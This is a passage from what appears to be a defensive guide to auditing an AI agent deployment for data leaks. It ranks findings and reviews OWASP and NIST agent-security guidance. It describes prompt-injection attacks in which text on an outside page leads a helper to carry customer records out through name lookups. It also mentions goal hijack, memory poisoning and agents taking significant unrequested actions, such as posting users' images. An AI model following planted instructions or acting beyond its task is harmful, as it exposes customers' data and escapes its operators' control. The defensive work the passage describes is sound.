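The shop could do the same by having a colleague secretly add five harmless connections to servers it owns. If the audit found four of these along with 14 real crossings, its detection rate would be 80%, which suggests 14/0.8 = 17.5 real crossings in total. This estimate is useful only if the planted connections are as hard to find as the real ones, and with such small numbers, one crossing more or less changes it considerably. A high estimate can justify further searching, but no estimate can show that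 the audit is complete.

### Ranking the findings

The shop can't fix everything at once, so it ranks its findings by what someone could reach, who could reach it, and whether anyone at the shop would notice.

| Rank | Finding | What is reachable | By whom | Would the shop notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The helper holds the database credential, and name lookups can carry data out | Every customer's record | Anyone who can put text on a page the helper reads | No |
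| 2 | An order number opens an account | One customer's order and address at a time | Anyone who sees a parcel label | Only if a customer complains |
| 3 | A developer's laptop has the payment key | Refunds | Anyone who gets into the laptop | Only by matching the logs |
| 4 | Crash reports contain customer notes | Notes about many customers | The error-reporting company, or anyone who breaks into it | Not without the canary |
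| 5 | The agent shows addresses in the staff channel | Addresses that staff ask about | One contractor | Yes, because the messages stay visible |

The top entry combines two findings that might each seem minor alone, because the helper has never used the database credential and the name lookup carried only a test string. Together with text from an outside page, they make up the lethal trifecta, so the auditor should look for combinations before ranking findings.

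The order is a matter of judgement. A shop that pays large refunds might put the payment key first. Multiplying scores for the three columns would make the ranking look more precise, but it would still depend on judgement. Some minor findings, such as the unused right to delete orders, take so little work to fix that the shop should fix them immediately.

### What OWASP's guidance covers and leaves out

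OWASP is an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present ten for agents:

1. Goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
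9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

This list covers several dangers that the seven steps do not check for. The shop's audit would not show whether one agent's mistake spreads through others, or whether a persuasive explanation could lead a clerk to approve a bad refund. The audit also largely leaves out poisoned memory, because it checks where notes go more than who can alter them.

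But the ten headings don't include one for oversharing without an attack or one for a model host that keeps prompts, although the latter could come under the supply chain. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak as goal hijack, which describes how the attack began and not how the data got out. A team that worked through the list by its headings might test whether its agent follows planted instructions but never test how data could leave.

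The OWASP list identifies risks, but a team needs other material to act on them. In *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Trent (2026) turns each risk into controls, detection ideas and checkpoints. For example, Trent recommends separating the system's instructions from all outside data to protect against goal hijack. Once a team has built such a control, it can use the audit steps to test whether the control works.

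OWASP has also published longer guides. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, released on November 10, 2026, covers design through assurance testing. Entro's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*, a vendor's summary of an earlier edition, recommends logging every tool call with its parameters and monitoring changes to memory, which would provide much of the evidence needed for step 6. A separate OWASP series covers data security. A team building a new agent would do better to start with the OWASP guides, because this audit requires a system to test.

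### What NIST's work covers and leaves out

Identity is the most developed part of NIST's work on agents. *Back to the Future* warns against five habits: sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting broad access, running them under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. The post recommends that organisations evaluate their current identity practices, which is close to step 2, and give each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it. If the shop did this, it could trace the three refunds that currently lead only to the service account.

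The detailed guidance does not exist yet. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, shows that the centre is still collecting comments on the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must now write instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one open question is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. This affects step 6, because temporary identities are useless in a log unless the platform also records which run used each one.

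The law firm says the project focuses on agents that a business controls and runs internally. That would include the shop's own agents, but not a customer's agent asking for a refund or an outside agent like the one that copied WorkOS's records. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that, if the project goes ahead, NIST's centre plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

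NIST is also preparing *overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one for single agents and one for several agents working together, but both are still proposals. The only outline available in October 2026 was for predictive AI, so it does not help the shop.

Two other NIST publications largely leave out ordinary oversharing. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until December 18. Because it deals with attacks, it is of little use when an agent needlessly includes a customer's address in a routine message. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers agents that take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. OpenAI's agents posting users'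 images would seem to qualify, but one unnecessary address in an email the agent was asked to write probably would not.

That guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. It covers what to do after finding a problem, which the seven steps do not. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before agents resume work, and informing the people affected. Before planting its first canary, the shop should decide who will do each of these, because an alert could come the same night.
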